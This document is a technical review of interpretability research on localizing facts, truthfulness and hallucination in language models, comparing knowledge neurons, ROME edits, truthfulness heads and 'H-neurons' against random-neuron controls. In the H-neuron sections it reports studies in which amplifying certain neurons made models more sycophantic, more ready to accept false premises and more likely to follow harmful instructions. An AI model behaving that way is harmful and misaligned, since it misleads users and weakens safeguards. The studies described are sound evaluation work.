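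| Model and dataset | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on rephrasings | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XL, CounterFact | 47.86% | 46.78% | 57.10% |
| T5-XL, ZsRE | 22.51% | 22.70% | 16.43% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 11.34% | 9.40% | 90.03% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 1.66% | 1.38% | 58.28% |

ROME scored 99.80% where the knowledge-neuron edit scored 1.66%.

A large change in a probability may not change the model's answer. Suppose that "Sydney" has a probability of 45% and "Canberra" 20%, a logit gap of about 0.8. Raising the probability of "Canberra" by 31%, the average effect of amplification in BERT, takes it to about 26%. "Sydney" still leads with about 42%, because the logit of "Canberra" rose by only 0.35.

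Such a shift supports only the claim that the neurons contribute to the answer. If they held the whole fact, removing them should remove the answer, unless other components hold a copy.

### One fact, several sets of neurons

When Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that didn't recur across prompts, they assumed that all wordings of a fact share the neurons that matter. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this assumption by keeping a separate set of neurons for each wording. Their consistency score for a fact is

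consistency = (neurons found for more than one wording) / (neurons found for any wording)

For example, if three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G}, only A appears in more than one set. It is one of seven neurons, so the score is 1/7, or 0.14. A stricter version that counts only neurons found for every wording would give zero.

Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. By this lenient standard, 42% of facts in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA-2-7B and 77% in LLaMA-3-8B were inconsistent under all three localization methods. Even the facts that passed averaged only 0.16 to 0.25, so most of their neurons appeared for only one wording. The three methods are variants of the same gradient technique and could share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be.

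An erasure experiment makes measurement error a less likely explanation. The researchers located neurons using one wording of a question, set their output weights to zero and asked the question again. In LLaMA-3-8B, this erased the answer to the original wording for 34% of inconsistent facts, but erased the answers to other wordings for only 4%. For consistent facts, the figures were 28% and 30%. The neurons found using one wording of an inconsistent fact therefore affected the answer, but mostly for that wording.

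Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised that figure from 4% to 40%. It also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%, so some of the forgetting may have come from general damage to the model.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, query localization, in which neurons correspond to questions rather than facts, and attention selects the neurons for each question. As evidence for the second part, they weakened the strongest attention scores. The activations of the question's own neurons fell, while those of random neurons and of neurons for other wordings barely changed. This fits their account, but some such influence is to be expected, because an MLP block receives information from other positions only through attention.

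Finding different neurons for rephrased questions also doesn't rule out a shared mechanism. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared the circuits (sets of connections between components) found for paraphrases of one prompt in a task about people's names. Each circuit could include up to 500 connections. The circuits varied, but 66 connections appeared in all of them.

### What a new wording can test

Suppose a repair changes the answer to "The capital of Australia is" from "Sydney" to "Canberra". The researcher can test the repair on "Australia's capital city is", which the model also got wrong before the repair. If the answer is still "Sydney", the repair may have acted on the wording, for instance by changing how the model responds to the phrase "The capital of". In that case, it should also affect the answer to "The capital of Canada is". A repair has not fixed the fact about Australia if it changes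 answers about other countries in the same wording but not answers about Australia in other wordings.

A repair can also fail on the new wording simply because it is too small. If "Canberra" trails the wrong answer by 0.8 logits on the first prompt and by 2.0 on the second, a repair that raises it by 1.1 relative to that answer corrects only the first, even if it acts on the same fault in both. Measuring the change in logits on each prompt would reveal this.

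The new wordings must be ones that nobody used to find the neurons or fit the repair. Chen and colleagues' improved method favours neurons with high scores across all wordings. It raised erasure on other wordings of inconsistent facts from 4% to 30% in LLaMA-3-8B, with a 9% increase in perplexity. But they measured the improvement on the same wordings that the method used to select neurons, so the result doesn't show that the erasure would carry over to a new wording.

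The rewordings also need to differ enough from the original question. Yao and colleagues note that standard paraphrases often make only minor changes, which may be why the second column of their results is close to the first. Niu and colleagues replaced the subject with a synonym. After they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also tested reversed facts. If a model had been edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, they expected it to say that Rome is the capital of Canada. Reversing the fact is a less useful test of a diagnosis, because the reversed prompt starts from a different subject and may depend on a separate lookup.

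If a repair also works on unseen wordings, that supports a claim about the fact, but a repair that only inserts the answer can pass the same test. Adding a large "Canberra" vector would correct every wording of the question about Australia's capital, but it would also make the model complete "The largest city in Australia is" with "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, found this kind of error in GPT-J. After edits with ROME, the model kept only 37.4% of its answers to questions that mostly asked about other attributes of the edited subject.

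### The case for knowledge neurons

One defence of knowledge neurons is that the original edit was too crude to test the idea. It adds a fixed multiple of a word's embedding, regardless of the model or fact. Pan and colleagues instead trained a vector for each selected neuron. In GPT-J, their edits succeeded 99.8% of the time, and 90.6% when the question used another name for the subject. Their method left 84.2% of answers unchanged on the questions where ROME left 37.4% unchanged. The original knowledge-neuron edit produced the target answer in 18.1% of cases, less than the 21.5% for the unedited model.

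Changing a few neurons can therefore be enough to change a fact with limited side effects. But Pan and colleagues trained the vectors to produce the new answer, as ROME does, so their result doesn't show that those neurons held the old fact.

Another possibility is that single neurons are the wrong unit. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma-2 models invented personal data and then tried to erase it. Erasing by neurons worked for about 65% of the original questions but only 25% of rephrasings. They also tried erasing by features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons, found by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. This worked for about 80% of the original questions and 70% of rephrasings, and did less damage to unrelated facts.

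*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) is more critical of the approach. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the attribution method selected many of the same neurons for nearly all of 20 factual prompts, and zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons regulate the output and that the method detects influence rather than storage. The rise is puzzling because zeroing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the 20 neurons interact or they were ranked without regard to sign. The study covers one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the criticism applies to BERT.

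In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent support for tracing knowledge to single neurons. They looked for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one person, place or organisation across prompts about different attributes. This selection doesn't use the model's answers, so it avoids the circularity in Dai and colleagues' suppression test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known subjects. The same neuron usually ranked first when the subject's name was misspelled, shortened to an acronym or written in another language.

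Reversing the sign of Barack Obama's neuron and tripling its strength cut a normalized recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a similar test. The researchers then replaced the subject's name with "X", gave that position an average subject vector and activated the original subject's neurons. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. They chose the best strength for each subject, which probably inflates the 63.3% figure. The effects were weaker in other model families.

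These neurons identify a subject rather than a single fact about it, which fits an early step in subject enrichment better than the original idea of knowledge neurons. The neuron for Australia, neuron 8982 in layer 1, passed the suppression test. A model that answers "Sydney" has probably identified the country correctly, so a fault in this neuron is unlikely to explain the error. Yona and colleagues didn't test it as a repair either, since they scored the injections only on questions the model already answered correctly.

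## Truthfulness heads and random heads

A model can answer a question wrongly in one context and correctly in another. One explanation is that the model has the right answer internally, but the signal about what is true, carried by a small set of attention heads, has too little influence on the output. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, strengthened this signal in selected heads and doubled a model's score on a test of truthfulness. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, got similar or larger improvements by intervening on randomly chosen heads.

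### Finding and shifting the heads

Li and colleagues developed their method on LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on questions paired with true or false answers, and save every head's output at the last token. Each output is a list of 128 numbers.
2. For each head, train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts from the head's output whether the answer is true.
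3. Choose the heads with the most accurate probes. For each one, compute the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
4. Add a multiple of that direction to the head's output at every token while the model writes an answer.

If o is a head's output, θ the direction and σ the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, the last step replaces o with

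o + ασθ

where α sets the strength. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and α = 15, which shifts each head by 15 standard deviations.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. A model can always avoid falsehoods by replying "I have no comment", so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The method raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Researchers still use the method for comparison. For example, *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) applies it to Llama-3.1-8B with the same number of heads and the same strength.

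In LLaMA-7B, the score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. With random directions instead, it rose only to 31.2%, so the direction mattered, but this control doesn't test the choice of heads. Steering all 1,024 heads gave 35.4%, which suggests that steering only some heads works better, but not that the probes select the right ones.

### Sixteen chosen heads against sixteen random ones

Wang and Veitch tested the choice of heads in Alpaca-7B by comparing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes against 16 random sets of 16 heads. For each random set, they computed the directions in the usual way and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads scored significantly higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

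Wang and Veitch suspected that this comparison was unfair, because the same activations determine both which heads to edit and how to edit them. If a head's output barely differs between true and false answers, the difference between its two averages is mostly noise, and the edit pushes the output in an almost random direction. Li and colleagues had already found that pushing heads in random directions has very little effect. The random heads may therefore have done worse because they received worse edits, which would make the comparison weaker evidence for the diagnosis than it appears.

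### Training an edit for each location

To make the comparison fairer, Wang and Veitch searched for the best edit at each set of heads. They used a preference objective called IPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, let

h = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)]

where π₀ is the probability under the original model and π the probability under the edited one. Training minimizes the average of

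(h − 1/(2τ))²

The quantity h measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the truthful answer. The constant τ sets a target for this shift, so that training doesn't push the odds up without limit. Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, which correspond to targets for h from 5 down to 1. At h = 1, the odds of the truthful answer over the false one are about 2.7 times what they were before the edit.

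They also had to confine the edit to particular heads. Let o now stand for the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined into one list of 4,096 numbers, and let W be the matrix that converts this list into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream. The two kinds of edit change the attention output as follows:

- original edit: W(o + αθ), with the standard deviations folded into θ
- trained edit: W(o + (a·o)b)

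The vector b replaces the fixed direction θ, and the number a·o replaces the fixed strength α, so the strength depends on the prompt. The edit is a rank-one update because it changes W by the product of one column and one row. Wang and Veitch restrict the edit to chosen heads by setting b to zero outside the 128 entries that belong to each of those heads. They then train a and b on the TruthfulQA answer pairs.

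Trained edits to the 16 chosen heads worked far better than the original edit. They worked about as well as rank-one updates to every head in the model, which Wang and Veitch treat as the best achievable result. But trained edits to the same random sets of heads as before often worked just as well.

Wang and Veitch then trained edits for 24 random heads, one head at a time. For five of these heads, the edit also worked as well as updating the model everywhere, and none of the five had a highly accurate probe. They conclude that a successful edit at a location provides little or no evidence that the model encodes truthfulness there. Hase and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about layers when they edited facts in GPT-J.

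### Why so many heads work

The single-head result helps explain the result for sets of 16. If about a fifth of all heads are good enough on their own, as 5 of 24 suggests, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance of containing at least one. Random sets of 16 would then nearly always succeed, even though most individual heads fail. Location matters somewhat, since 19 of the 24 heads failed, but probe accuracy didn't predict which ones would work.

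One reason may be that probes measure the wrong property. Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026) point out in *LocUS* that a probe ranks heads by how well they detect a property, which can differ from how strongly they write it into the residual stream. They instead tried to reconstruct each head's output from the output-matrix vectors of relevant words, and chose the heads for which this worked much better than average. With the same number of heads, their method beat Li and colleagues' in eight of nine combinations of model and task, covering toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). However, the two methods also differed in the direction and strength of their edits, and the paper included no comparison with random heads.

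The trained edits are also less local than they appear. Wang and Veitch restrict b but not a, so the strength of an edit at one head can depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. An edit to a random head's output could therefore use information about truth that other heads carry. Repeating the experiment with a fixed edit strength would test this.

### What a trained edit measures

A trained edit shows what changing a location can make the model do, whereas the diagnosis is about what that location does in the unedited model. Training can make a head contribute to truthful answers even if it normally has nothing to do with them, so successful edits to random heads don't show that the probed heads are irrelevant. The probes still show that those heads carry information about whether an answer is true. But because edits to random heads also work, the success of a trained edit can't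 be used to single out the probed heads.

Liu and Chen provide more direct evidence that optimization can find such routes. When they barred their optimizer from the part of the activation space that contained the genuine signal, it still found successful interventions, mostly through the silent pathways they had planted in the models. They also ran this restricted search on an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, using a task about matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, and about 30% of the successful interventions depended on abnormal activity in later layers. Trained edits at different locations may also work in different ways. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of vectors trained to improve reasoning, found that vectors at different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

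The weaker edit in the original comparison uses only a difference that already exists in a head's activity. This arguably makes it more informative than the stronger edit, because a head with no such difference should fail the test. But the probes had already measured that difference, so when the edit works better at the probed heads, the result partly repeats the evidence used to select them.

The trained edits also don't show that any behaviour can be trained in any part of a model. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026, *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*) taught Llama-3.1-8B new facts by training small updates in only a quarter of its layers at a time. The model learned 32.4% of the facts when they trained early layers and 52.1% when they trained late layers, compared with 89.6% when they trained every layer. On questions that required applying the facts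 in new ways, late layers scored 42.7 percentage points higher than early ones, and late layers also did better in four other models. Location therefore seems to matter more for learning specific new facts than for becoming more truthful on TruthfulQA. The comparison is loose, though, because one study varied the layers and the other varied the heads.

### Edits that restore natural activity

The objection to trained edits mostly does not apply to an edit that only restores an activation from a successful run, because nobody has optimized that edit to produce the desired answer. The edit by Li and colleagues does not restore an activation in this way, because it shifts a head by 15 standard deviations, far outside its usual range.

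*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares natural and oversized edits on two word tasks. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. The researchers shuffled the answers among each prompt's ten worked examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, then tried to restore the right output by changing the model's state at the last token.

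| Edit | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the state from the intact prompt at one layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Restore it at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add a steering vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the same vector at 77 times (Qwen) or 26 times (Llama) natural size | 54% | 82% |

The percentages show how much each edit favoured the right answer, relative to the edit in the first row. That edit effectively inserts the answer, because it includes the last layer, where the state directly determines the output.

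Restoring natural activity at one location therefore avoids the objection but may have almost no effect. The location could still matter, since later layers can read the shuffled examples from other positions. The oversized vectors work, but they raise the same question as the trained edits. In Llama, other vectors of the same size had little or no positive effect, but in Qwen, three vectors made from other prompts or tasks worked slightly better than the intended one.

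A natural edit can work if later steps use what the edited location holds. Shih and colleagues also trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its current state after each one. They then changed one part of the model's internal representation of a written state by the average difference between two states, without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another. With equal-rank edits in random directions, it did so in about 2% of cases. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply inserted an answer. The truthfulness heads lack this kind of evidence, although Shih and colleagues had trained their model to store the state in a known place.

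Combining values from different natural states can produce an unnatural state. Grant and colleagues give the example of states that fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one state on the edge with the second coordinate of another can produce a state up to about 1.4r from the centre, outside the circle. Restoring one head from a successful run similarly combines that head's activity with activity from a failed run, though this need not change the answer.

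Ablation is another way to test heads, and it doesn't train anything new into the model. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) ablated 12 sets of heads that other methods had selected in models that handle images and text, and compared them with random heads from the same layers. Seven sets had a larger effect than any of the 20 random draws, while at least four did not stand out from them. Random controls can therefore distinguish good choices of heads from bad ones when the edit only removes a contribution. Ablating the truthfulness heads would test whether the model needs them, which Wang and Veitch describe as a stronger standard for localization.

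### A case where random sites lose

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that targeted steering did beat random steering. They steered at most 100 individual activations, each a single number within a layer. They chose activations that were consistently higher or lower in correct responses than in incorrect responses to the same questions, then scaled each one up or down accordingly.

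Steering Gemma2-9B-it with the chosen activations raised its average accuracy on three commonsense and two maths datasets from 78.21% to 83.96%, a gain of 5.75 points. Steering with random activations raised it to 79.08%, a gain of 0.87 points.

This result doesn't contradict Wang and Veitch, because Feng and colleagues didn't train an edit for each location. Their comparison resembles the first one in Alpaca, where the chosen heads also did better than random ones, and it has the same weakness. The scores used to select the activations also determine whether to scale them up or down. For a random activation that is higher for the correct response about half the time, this choice is nearly arbitrary. The scores also set the strength of each edit, but this probably matters less, since the chosen activations still reached 83.04% when all edits had equal strength.

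The tasks differ as well. Solving a maths problem takes several steps, and a general push towards truthful-sounding answers probably wouldn't help much. The result is good evidence that the selection method improves simple steering, but it doesn't show that the chosen activations caused the original errors.

### Misconceptions and missing facts

With trained edits, the probed heads' only remaining advantage over random heads was a slightly higher score on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. A model can rank these answers correctly and still write something else, because it may give them all low probabilities. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have a special influence on what the model "knows" rather than on what it writes, but they don't regard the difference in scores as rigorous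 evidence. The difference may also reflect how the heads were chosen, since the probes were trained to separate true from false answers in the same dataset.

TruthfulQA is also a poor test of failed recall. When Li and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the unedited model answered seven years of bad luck, while the edited one answered that the pieces will break. This correction only requires the model to stop repeating a superstition. Prompting can also make answers more truthful. Putting about 5% of the TruthfulQA questions and their answers in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score on the test from 30.5% to 49.5%, while steering with the same amount of data raised it to 43.5%. If the model can switch to more truthful answers this easily, it is less surprising that many different heads can cause the switch.

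The original edit adds the same directions whatever the question. When a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, the edit could help if "Canberra" was already a close second, but it can't supply a fact that the model has failed to recall. Li and colleagues also tested their edit on two sets of ordinary factual questions, measuring how often LLaMA-7B preferred the right answer to a plausible false one. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These gains suggest that the edit has some effect beyond misconceptions, but neither test compared the chosen heads with random ones.

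## Hallucination neurons and random neurons

In December 2025, researchers reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's MLP blocks are enough to predict when it will hallucinate, that is, state something false as if it were true. They called these H-neurons and found that scaling them up or down mainly changed how readily the model went along with the user, for instance by accepting a false premise. Several studies in 2026 tested whether the same neurons affect factual accuracy. Most compared H-neurons with random neurons, as Wang and Veitch had compared truthfulness heads with random heads.

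### How a classifier selects the neurons

The original researchers sampled ten answers to each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time without declining. GPT-4o marked which tokens of each response contained the answer itself.

They then scored every neuron by its share of its MLP block's output. If h is the block's output at one token and h_j is the part that neuron j adds, the contribution score is

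CETT_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.3 to an output of length 10 scores 0.03. Because the score uses only lengths, it doesn't reveal whether the neuron pushed towards the right answer or away from it.

The researchers averaged these scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They trained a linear classifier to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, so that it would ignore neurons that are active for any answer or any text. Training minimized

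prediction error + λ Σ|w_j|

where w_j is the weight of neuron j. The second term, called an L1 penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which contribute more during false answers, are the H-neurons.

The researchers chose the penalty strength λ partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours sets of neurons whose removal does little harm, so good TriviaQA accuracy after suppression would be weak evidence for the diagnosis. The questions could also bias the classifier, since a model may be less familiar with the subjects of questions it always gets wrong.

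### What the scaling changed

To test for a causal effect, the researchers multiplied the activation of each H-neuron by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model answered questions that contained false premises, adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, or followed harmful instructions. Amplifying the neurons generally made the model more compliant.

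None of these tests involves repairing a failure of recall. The model either repeats false information from the prompt or abandons a right answer it has already recalled when put under pressure. Suppressing H-neurons might help the model stick to what it knows, but that is different from changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" when nobody has misled it. The researchers concluded that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons was not an effective way to control hallucination.

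The effect on compliance does seem real. In *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, a replication on a personal blog, Nguyen found that amplifying 38 H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B made the model adopt false information from the prompt 6.3 percentage points more often. Scaling random neurons had no such effect. Results changed on only 14% of the test items and stayed the same at every scaling strength on the rest.

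The result for harmful instructions was less certain. Nguyen first measured a rise of 6.2 points with responses cut off at 256 tokens, the limit in the original study. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the rise was 3.0 points and no longer statistically significant. Without amplification, the model often began with a long disclaimer, so the shorter limit cut off the harmful part that followed.

### Detection across domains

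If H-neurons reflect a general mechanism of hallucination, a classifier trained on trivia should also detect errors in law or finance. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested this in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier in each of six domains (general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code) and applied each one to all six.

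The detection scores are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers averaged 0.783 on the domain they were trained on but only 0.563 on other domains. Transfer between law and science worked better, at about 0.7 in each direction. A classifier trained on code in a Nemotron model scored 0.210 on moral questions, far worse than guessing, though this test had only 66 answers.

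Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, but their domains also differ in the type of task. The general-knowledge questions have free-form answers, while the finance task is to label the sentiment of a sentence and the code task is to decide whether a program has a vulnerability. A classifier could learn to detect a particular kind of answer instead of errors. If a model's errors are mostly "yes" answers in one task and mostly "no" answers in another, a classifier that learned to detect "yes" in the first task will do worse than chance in the second.

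Detection transfers better between sets of factual questions. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) used very small sets of neurons to predict errors before the model began its answer, including on factual questions unlike those used to select the neurons. It did not test any interventions and explicitly does not claim that the neurons cause the errors.

Vaddi and Vaddi intervened on neurons in three of their models, using 200 new questions per domain. Setting the H-neurons to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.0019 (p = 0.316), or about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.0006. Intervening on random neurons had almost no effect at any strength. They conclude that H-neurons are useful markers of hallucination, but that such a small number of them is not sufficient to control it.

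### Five diagnostics

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, examined how the neurons are selected. They studied Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 MLP neurons, using TriviaQA, the biomedical questions in BioASQ and the web questions in NQ-Open. They proposed five diagnostics for any claim that a few neurons are responsible for a behaviour.

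| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate selected neurons with unselected ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 do |
| Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Compare with a classifier that spreads its weights | Fewer than half of the neurons rank near the top | 0% to 25% do |
| Scale random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons have a similar effect | On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 2.4 points with H-neurons and 1.4 with random neurons |
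| Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Little or no overlap | The three datasets shared no neuron |

Overlap here means the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The 22 neurons are the total from three separate selections, one for each dataset.

The correlations matter because of the L1 penalty. Suppose that two neurons always have the same contribution score and that their weights in the classifier must sum to 2. The penalty is |2| + |0| = 2 if one neuron gets all the weight and |1| + |1| = 2 if they share it equally, so it doesn't determine how the weight is divided. When two neurons have similar but not identical scores, small chance variations in the training data can determine which one the classifier keeps.

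The classifier in the third diagnostic penalizes squared weights instead. Splitting the weight evenly between two neurons then gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, compared with 2² = 4 for putting it all on one, so the classifier keeps both. In Gemma 3 4B, this classifier's top-ranked neurons mostly differed from those the L1 classifier had selected. A related problem, which Nguyen found, is that the highest-ranked H-neuron dropped out of the classifier when the penalty was weaker.

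The TriviaQA and BioASQ sets had four neurons in common, though, which would almost never happen if neurons were selected at random from so many candidates. One of these, neuron 4146 in layer 16, also appeared in the BioASQ set from MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues suggest that the classifier picks representatives from larger groups of correlated neurons. The results therefore support the claim that these groups carry information about errors, but they give little reason to blame the particular neurons selected.

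Neurons that are active together can still write different vectors into the residual stream, so one of them might affect the answer while the others don't. Correlations can't show whether this happens. Cavus and colleagues propose testing it by suppressing unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected ones, but they did not do so.

### Suppression lowered accuracy

They did run the simpler test, with 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The table gives the share of right answers.

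| Model and questions | No change | H-neurons set to zero | H-neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing H-neurons produced fewer right answers in both models, when it should have produced more if those neurons caused factual errors. Doubling them also lowered accuracy in both, so it wasn't the case that adjusting the neurons in one direction improved answers and adjusting them in the other worsened them. General disruption could explain the lower accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether suppression damaged other abilities.

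Even so, they say the results confirm causal control, with an effect that random neurons don't reproduce. They base this on McNemar's test, which is used to check whether, among the questions whose result differs between two conditions, more changed one way than the other. The test gave p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma. But it compared suppression with no edit, so it can't show that H-neurons differ from random ones.

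In Gemma, suppressing H-neurons reduced correct answers by about 12 in 500, while suppressing random neurons reduced them by about 7. The paper reports neither a test of this difference of about 5 questions nor the spread of the random results. In MedGemma, suppressing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, but suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. If random neurons can shift accuracy that much, the 0.9-point drop is not evidence that H-neurons are special.

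The p-values may also overstate the evidence. The drop in MedGemma is only four or five questions per run, which seems too few to give p = 0.026 in a single run, so the test probably pooled the five runs. If the runs reused the same questions, the pooled answers were not independent.

Cavus and colleagues counted any response with an explicit refusal as wrong, which leaves open one defence of H-neurons. If H-neurons promote compliance, suppressing them could make a model say "I don't know" more often, which would reduce false statements without improving accuracy. Accuracy would fall if the model also declined questions that it would have answered correctly. Counting right answers, false answers and refusals separately would test this. But a refusal does not repair a recall error, even if it is better than a false answer.

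### Reading a random-neuron control

To show that selected neurons have a different effect from random ones, the test has to compare the two interventions directly, on the same questions. A significant effect for selected neurons and a non-significant one for random neurons do not show that the difference between them is significant. For example, intervening on the selected neurons might change accuracy by 2.4 points (p = 0.01), and intervening on the random ones might change it by 1.4 points (p = 0.10). Only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but the one-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

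Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, made this comparison on medical questions, using four models and four datasets. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on their scale, and steering random neurons changed it by 0.008, a difference of 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096). After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons. Stronger steering didn't reliably improve the answers.

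This result is stronger evidence against neuron-level control than the Gemma comparison is for it. The selected neurons could still have a small special effect, since the interval doesn't rule one out. Some tests also included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, and most interventions were at a single layer.

As with knowledge neurons, the random neurons should be about as active as the selected ones. A classifier trained on contribution scores selects the H-neurons, so they may add more to the residual stream than typical neurons. Unless researchers match the random neurons by contribution score as well as layer, H-neurons could have an advantage because changing them disturbs the model more.

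When neither set has an effect, as in the experiment by Vaddi and Vaddi, the control provides little evidence about the selected neurons. Either the intervention was too small to change any answers, or neither set affects accuracy. The first explanation would be less likely if the same intervention changed some other behaviour, such as compliance.

Random neurons can also be a control for detecting hallucinations. Vankadaru and colleagues trained classifiers on chosen neurons and on random neurons from the same layer. The chosen neurons did better only in small sets, mainly those with fewer than about 50 neurons. In the medical model BioMistral, a classifier trained on 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier. They conclude that information about hallucination is spread across many neurons.

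Part of that information may concern the type of question. Meditron, another of the medical models, gave wrong answers to 74% of one set of exam questions and 5% of one set of questions about research papers. Based on the published counts, a classifier given only the dataset each question came from, out of four, would reach an AUROC of about 0.77, close to the actual classifier's 0.796. The actual classifier scored only about 0.6 when trained and tested on a single set of exam questions. A classifier using random neurons could probably distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers, which would make random neurons look almost as good as chosen ones. This explanation works less well for Llama-3.1-8B, where detection scores within single datasets ranged from 0.785 to 0.974.

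### A partial success with citations

The best result for suppression comes from a study of invented references. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-32B to list papers on computer science topics and checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each. They selected a separate set of neurons for each field. To avoid choosing arbitrarily among correlated neurons, they combined the L1 penalty with a small penalty on squared weights, repeated the selection on 20 random subsamples, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the subsamples.

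Setting the 224 title neurons to zero raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and setting the 78 author neurons to zero raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose slightly for identifiers but fell for years and venues. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy for all five fields, with title accuracy falling to 59.9%.

Chen and colleagues compared the two interventions directly and got p = 0.062. They treated the five fields as the sample, and the lowest p-value this test can give with five is 0.031, so we can infer little about the size of the effect from a result above the usual threshold of 0.05. The small number of references is a bigger concern. They requested only about 100 per condition, so the gain in title accuracy amounts to six or seven references, and the standard error of the original accuracy is about four percentage points.

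The model may also have scored higher without correcting its earlier mistakes. It wrote a new list each time, so it could have improved by citing different papers, perhaps more famous ones. Other results fit this explanation. Suppressing the neurons for authors raised author accuracy to 23.7%, but amplifying the neurons for identifiers fourfold raised it just as much, and suppressing the neurons for years raised it to 23.2%. Asking the model for the authors of the same paper before and after suppression would show whether it had recovered a missing fact.

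### Predicting, influencing and causing an error

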